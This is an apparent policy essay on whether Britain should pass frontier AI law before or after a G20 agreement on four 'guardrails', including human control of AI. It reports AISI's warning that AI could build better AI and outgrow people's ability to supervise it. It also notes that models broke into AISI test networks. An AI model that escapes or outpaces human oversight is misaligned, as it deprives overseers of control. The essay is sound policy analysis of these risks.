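The directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) had written to Burnham the day before the hearing. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies' use of AI to build their next models seemed to be speeding up development. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Burnham reading parts of the letter to the committee. The directors thought it "highly uncertain" whether AI could one day build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to supervise and control it if development continued as it was.

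According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the letter gives figures for how much work the companies have already handed over to AI. For each day an OpenAI researcher works, AI agents under their direction do an average of almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The research organisation METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

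These figures come from the companies or depend on their internal data, and an hour of an agent's work may achieve much less than an hour of a researcher's. Still, they all support the same conclusion, and the changes happened within a year.

The directors also wrote that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. This warning is awkward for a plan whose main deadline is almost a year away. The lack of a reliable method also makes the plan harder to carry out, because governments cannot order companies to use one that does not exist.

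### The four guardrails

Burnham wants countries to agree on four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office published a short version of each, and Burnham added some detail at the hearing.

The first is human control, which means AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is openness. Developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is independent checking of how well developers manage those risks. Burnham suggested that the experts could work inside the companies. The fourth is that developers would build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

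Governments could turn openness and independent checking into rules fairly easily, since California, New York and the EU already have some such rules. Human control is harder to legislate for. A law could require a developer to contain and monitor its models and show evidence that it can shut them down, but these measures would not guarantee control. The fourth guardrail combines a general hope with a demanding restriction on who can use the most capable models.

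The details will matter more than the guardrails. Everyone can agree that developers should report incidents quickly, but the deadlines in existing laws range from 24 hours to 15 days. California's definition of an incident also did not cover the Hugging Face hack. AISI has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. If the standards define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it, other governments will have a specific proposal to accept or reject.

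A royal initiative shows how much easier it is to agree on general principles. ABC News reported in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) that the King and technology leaders unveiled a set of AI principles on 4 December. People from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon helped to write them in about three months. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ten principles are voluntary, with no list of signatories and no means of enforcement.

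### What a G20 agreement would be in law

The G20 is an informal group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, with no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. It works by consensus, so any member can block a joint text. After G20 ministers agreed a statement on innovation in September 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called consensus in the group "no small feat" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026).

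The G20's finance ministers had less success that week. China accepted only part of their text because it objected to wording on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The G20 (2026) released the result as a chair's statement. Britain could do the same if the Compact failed to win everyone's support, but a chair's statement would not commit the objectors to anything.

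Even a G20 text that every member accepts is normally a political promise that does not bind them under international law. It takes effect without ratification or a minimum number of participants. British ministers would not have to lay it before Parliament, because the rules on ratification cover only binding treaties. Governments can therefore act on it or abandon it at once. The Compact would not affect the UK's separate decision on whether to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention.

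G20 members could later turn the Compact into a treaty, but some politicians want to start with one. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD calling for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. A treaty would bind the countries that ratified it, but it would take longer than the Compact.

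The global minimum tax on large companies is a good guide to what may happen to the Compact. G20 leaders endorsed the tax in October 2021. It did not need a treaty, but each country had to put it into national law, and Britain's version took effect at the end of 2023. The United States never adopted matching rules. In January 2025 Donald Trump declared that the deal had no force there, and other countries later agreed to exempt American companies from much of it.

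Britain followed Burnham's preferred order in that case, waiting for a common text before legislating. This made sense for a tax that companies might avoid by moving their profits abroad. But a working British law came more than two years after the leaders' endorsement. At the same pace, a Compact agreed in November 2027 would lead to British rules at the beginning of 2030.

### Where the United States and China stand

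American officials have argued against the kind of agreement Burnham wants. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reported that on 1 September they urged G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to avoid new AI rules. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026) reported that a White House official also said the US would press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

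The next day, G20 ministers agreed a statement that suits the American position. They called on members "to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while still allowing international discussions. They also agreed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which governments should use existing sector rules where appropriate, limit new regulation to gaps, and consider what people lose if rules delay a useful technology.

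The US government can cite the sovereignty wording against any common set of AI rules. But Britain joined the consensus too, so its ministers could cite the same sentence in support of a UK AI Bill. The Carolina Principles also allow new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, and a model that helps to build its successor seems a clear example.

Trump said at the United Nations later in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). The White House worries about any measure that could let Chinese companies overtake American ones.

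That opposition may soften. Burnham told MPs that he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump, and a draft Senate bill would let the US government block unsafe models. The Democrats' victory in Congress may also help. But Trump will still be president when the G20 meets in 2027, and Congress cannot make him accept a joint text.

China is more open to global rules, but wants them to come through a different body. At Chapel Hill its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for a global system of AI governance with broad support, and for the UN to be the main channel for setting standards (Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026)). He also described open source as an inherent part of AI's development. This may clash with the fourth guardrail, because Burnham said that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", which is impossible once a company has published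 a model's weights.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart. Britain may therefore have to choose between a general text that both can accept and a detailed one that at least one of them rejects. A general text could still be useful if it included a common form for reporting incidents, which would not require either country to slow down its companies. If the talks failed, Britain could make a more detailed agreement with a smaller group of willing countries, but without the United States and China the agreement would not cover most frontier developers.

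### Trade pressure from Washington

Britain also has reason to fear that an AI law would damage its trade relations with the United States. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American officials suspended work on it that December. Press reports linked the suspension to frustration over British food standards and digital rules, including the digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenue of large online platforms.

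That dispute shows how Washington can use technology cooperation to put pressure on other British policies, though it was not about AI safety. Britain now has more to lose. In September 2026 Burnham said it was building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). AISI also needs American goodwill, because the US government can delay British access to new models. In July Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that Burnham's challenge would be to balance domestic priorities with rising geopolitical tensions.

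Waiting for the Compact would protect Britain from this pressure only if the United States agreed to it and kept its word. If Washington refused, it would object to a British frontier law as much in 2028 as in 2027. The digital services tax also shows that Britain can face American pressure without an AI law. Ministers could reduce the risk by copying duties that American states already impose. The White House would find it harder to call an incident-reporting rule an attack on American companies if those companies already had to follow a similar rule in California.

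### Reasons to wait

Ministers have long argued that AI is a global technology and that Britain must work with partners. This argument is most convincing for dangers that arise while a model is being developed, because a British ban on selling the model would then come too late. AISI's letter concerns what happens inside companies that use AI to build better AI, and most of these companies are in the United States or China. Only the governments of the countries where developers work can reliably inspect development, so on this argument British ministers should spend their limited time and influence on persuading those governments.

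That is a very good reason to seek an agreement, but it does not explain why Britain should delay its own law in the meantime. Google DeepMind is in London, and Parliament could require any company that sells frontier models in Britain to report incidents and give AISI access. The Compact would not govern what an American company does internally either, unless the United States put it into American law. Mostly different officials would negotiate the agreement and draft the bill, though both tasks would need the attention of the same few ministers.

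Investment is a more immediate worry. A developer choosing between London and Paris for a new research centre may see a British reporting rule as a sign of stricter ones to come, even if the rule itself matters little to it. If every G20 country adopted similar rules at once, no country would lose investment to another. This argument is strong for expensive duties, such as long approval processes, but weak for cheap ones. Developers have not left California over its disclosure law, and they already write most of the documents that a similar British law would require.

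A third worry is that Parliament would choose the wrong rules. AISI has not yet published its proposed standards, and its directors admit that current safety methods have serious limits. An Act passed in 2027 might require companies to run tests that experts had abandoned by 2028. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI partly because technical standards were late.

AI will still be changing after the summit in November 2027, so waiting until then would not remove the risk that a law goes out of date. Parliament can deal with that risk by putting the basic duties in an Act and the technical details in regulations, which ministers can update within months. A text that needs the consent of every G20 member will be harder to correct. Britain would also learn from applying its own rules. If companies reported hundreds of trivial incidents in the first year, for example, AISI could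 propose a better definition of a reportable incident to other countries.

Companies also have a legitimate complaint about conflicting rules. A large developer may soon have to report the same incident to authorities in the EU, California, New York and the UK, each with its own form and deadline. During an emergency, the engineers who should be fixing the problem would have to help lawyers fill in the forms. A single international standard would save that effort, and it would help small companies most because they have the fewest lawyers.

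But the first three of those places already have rules, so Britain cannot prevent the overlap by waiting. A non-binding text would also leave each country to write its own version, as the G20 ministers expected in their wording on sovereignty. Britain could keep the added burden small by accepting a report that a company had already written for another regulator, if it contained the necessary information. A later clause could replace the British duty with an international one that was at least as strict.

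Finally, a British law might make agreement less likely. Burnham wants Britain to be an honest broker, and American officials may doubt its neutrality if it has just given itself the power to block American models. A country can also lose bargaining power by giving away in advance what it could have traded. But nobody expects the host of the G20 to have no policies of its own, and the United States used its presidency to promote its hands-off approach. American officials would probably object more to a power to stop models than to a duty to report incidents, so the risk to an agreement is a reason to choose the first British duties carefully.

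### Reasons to act now

Supporters of an early law mainly argue that people in Britain need protection whatever the G20 decides. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie points out that when Labour promised binding regulation in 2024, its case relied heavily on abilities AI might one day have. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos model has found thousands of previously unknown security weaknesses. Ritchie concludes that Labour should now keep its promise.

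A British law would offer real but incomplete protection. It could make companies report incidents, give AISI access to models and help victims claim compensation, but it could not stop a foreign criminal from using a foreign model against a British hospital. The case for early protection is stronger for people whom AI treats unfairly. The four guardrails would not require anyone to tell a rejected job applicant that software had scored their interview, so waiting for the Compact would not help that applicant.

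Supporters also say that Britain would be more persuasive abroad if it had its own law. Burnham is asking other governments to make developers report incidents and accept independent checks, and a foreign minister could reasonably ask why British law does not generally require either. But there is little evidence that national laws persuade other countries to sign agreements, and the EU's AI Act has not won Trump over. AISI's expertise probably gives Britain more influence than a new law would. Announcing a bill with great publicity and then dropping it under American pressure would do more harm than having no bill.

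The most convincing argument is that Britain will need new domestic powers to carry out the Compact if ministers want it to bind companies. The table sets out what each guardrail would require.

| Guardrail | What the UK can do now | What Parliament would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Advise developers on how to contain and monitor their models | Power to require containment and to restrict or halt a model |
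| Openness about risks | Rely mostly on what developers choose to share | A duty to report serious incidents and disclose known risks |
| Independent checks | Test models if developers agree | A right of access to models and internal test results |
| AI for good, kept from bad actors | Fund useful research and prosecute criminals who misuse AI | Power to limit who can obtain the most dangerous models |

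The October clause in the cyber bill might provide some of these powers, but only over developers that matter to essential services. Ministers could instead try to meet the guardrails through voluntary promises, which a non-binding agreement would allow. That approach is weak because developers can refuse to cooperate. Gaydio reported that Anthropic refused to let AISI test its latest model before release. If the Compact promised independent checks and a developer refused them, Britain would have no general power to require them.

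Britain needs much the same domestic powers whether the G20 agrees a strong text, a weak text or none. An agreement might change when a report is due or which models count as dangerous, but it would hardly remove the need for someone in Britain to receive the report and act on it.

### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose ministers introduced a frontier AI bill in January 2027 and it became law that December. If they instead waited for the November summit and introduced the same bill in January 2028, it would become law in December 2028. During the extra year, the models it was meant to regulate would have become much more capable.

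METR's "time horizon" is a rough measure of what AI models can do. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is used here as a measure of difficulty, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in a few minutes.

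In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend held, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year (2<sup>12/3.6</sup>). The best public models would go from about 27 hours on METR's new tasks to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so a rise to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling about every 4.2 months. That comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks. METR's original estimate of the doubling time, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. The table applies all three doubling times, starting from 27 hours.

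| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 270 hours (10 times) | About 2,700 hours (100 times) |
| 4.2 months | About 195 hours (7 times) | About 1,400 hours (52 times) |
| 7 months | About 90 hours (3 times) | About 290 hours (11 times) |

These figures are not a forecast, because progress could slow if companies run short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up if AI takes over more of their research. The measure also becomes less certain as the horizon grows, because METR has to find out how long each task takes people, which is expensive for long tasks. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. A model that fails half the time may be of little use to a hospital, but a criminal who can try repeatedly may still find it useful.

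A tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the danger, and a British law would not stop horizons from growing. But if the law came a year later, regulators would begin work when models were far more capable, with a year's less experience of weaker ones. Even at the slowest rate in the table, horizons would more than triple in that year. AISI's own tests also suggest that models can improve a lot in a year. The models that broke into its hardest test network came only eight months after the first model to take over its small one.

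Suppose that waiting for an international agreement would delay a British law by a year, and that a year of the law's protection is worth 100 to Britain after subtracting what the law costs. Suppose also that there is a one in two chance of an agreement that would force Parliament to rewrite the law, at a cost of 60. Passing the law early then brings a gain of 100 and an expected loss of 30, leaving Britain 70 better off. Waiting would be better only if the rewrite cost more than 200, twice the value of a year's protection.

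Suppose that a good international agreement would be worth 1,000 to Britain. If passing a law first made that agreement 7 percentage points less likely, the expected loss would be 70, which would cancel out the whole gain. If the law made agreement more likely, the case for acting early would be stronger. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement that matters most is over how a law would affect the talks. Having to amend an Act is unlikely to justify a year's delay, but a real risk of driving the United States away from the talks might.

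Someone who thinks the law would do more harm than good would replace the 100 with a negative number, and so should oppose the bill after the summit as well as before it.

### Options in between

Instead of passing a full AI Act now or doing nothing until the end of 2027, Parliament could pass a short Act that gave a regulator basic powers and let ministers write the detailed rules after the summit. The regulator could then recruit staff and prepare during the talks, which would save time. But MPs would have to approve powers without knowing how ministers would use them, and critics made the same complaint about the October clause. The Act could partly address this by naming the companies it covered, listing the subjects of the regulations and ending the powers after a few years if ministers had not used them.

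Parliament could instead divide the duties according to how much they depend on other countries. Incident reporting, access for AISI and protection for whistleblowers would be useful in Britain even if no other country adopted them, so they could start at once. Controls on training and long approval processes are more likely to drive research abroad, so Parliament could include them in the same Act but delay them until other major countries had similar rules. An emergency power to halt a model is harder to assign to either group. It would protect people in Britain immediately but is the most likely to annoy the US government, so ministers might promise to consult the developer's home government whenever there was time.

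The most cautious option is to publish a draft bill early in 2027. A committee of MPs and peers could question experts and companies about it, and British diplomats could show other governments what the guardrails might mean in law. Ministers could then introduce the final version in the summer. It would probably still be in Parliament in November, so members could amend it to match whatever the G20 agreed. A draft would not bind anyone, so the US government would have less reason to object to it than to an Act.

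Ministers could also fail to act on a draft for years, as they have with the promise in the 2024 King's Speech. They could guard against this by announcing a date, such as January 2028, by which they would introduce a bill whether or not the summit succeeded. Other governments would then know that delaying the talks would not prevent British rules, though they could still influence those rules by negotiating.
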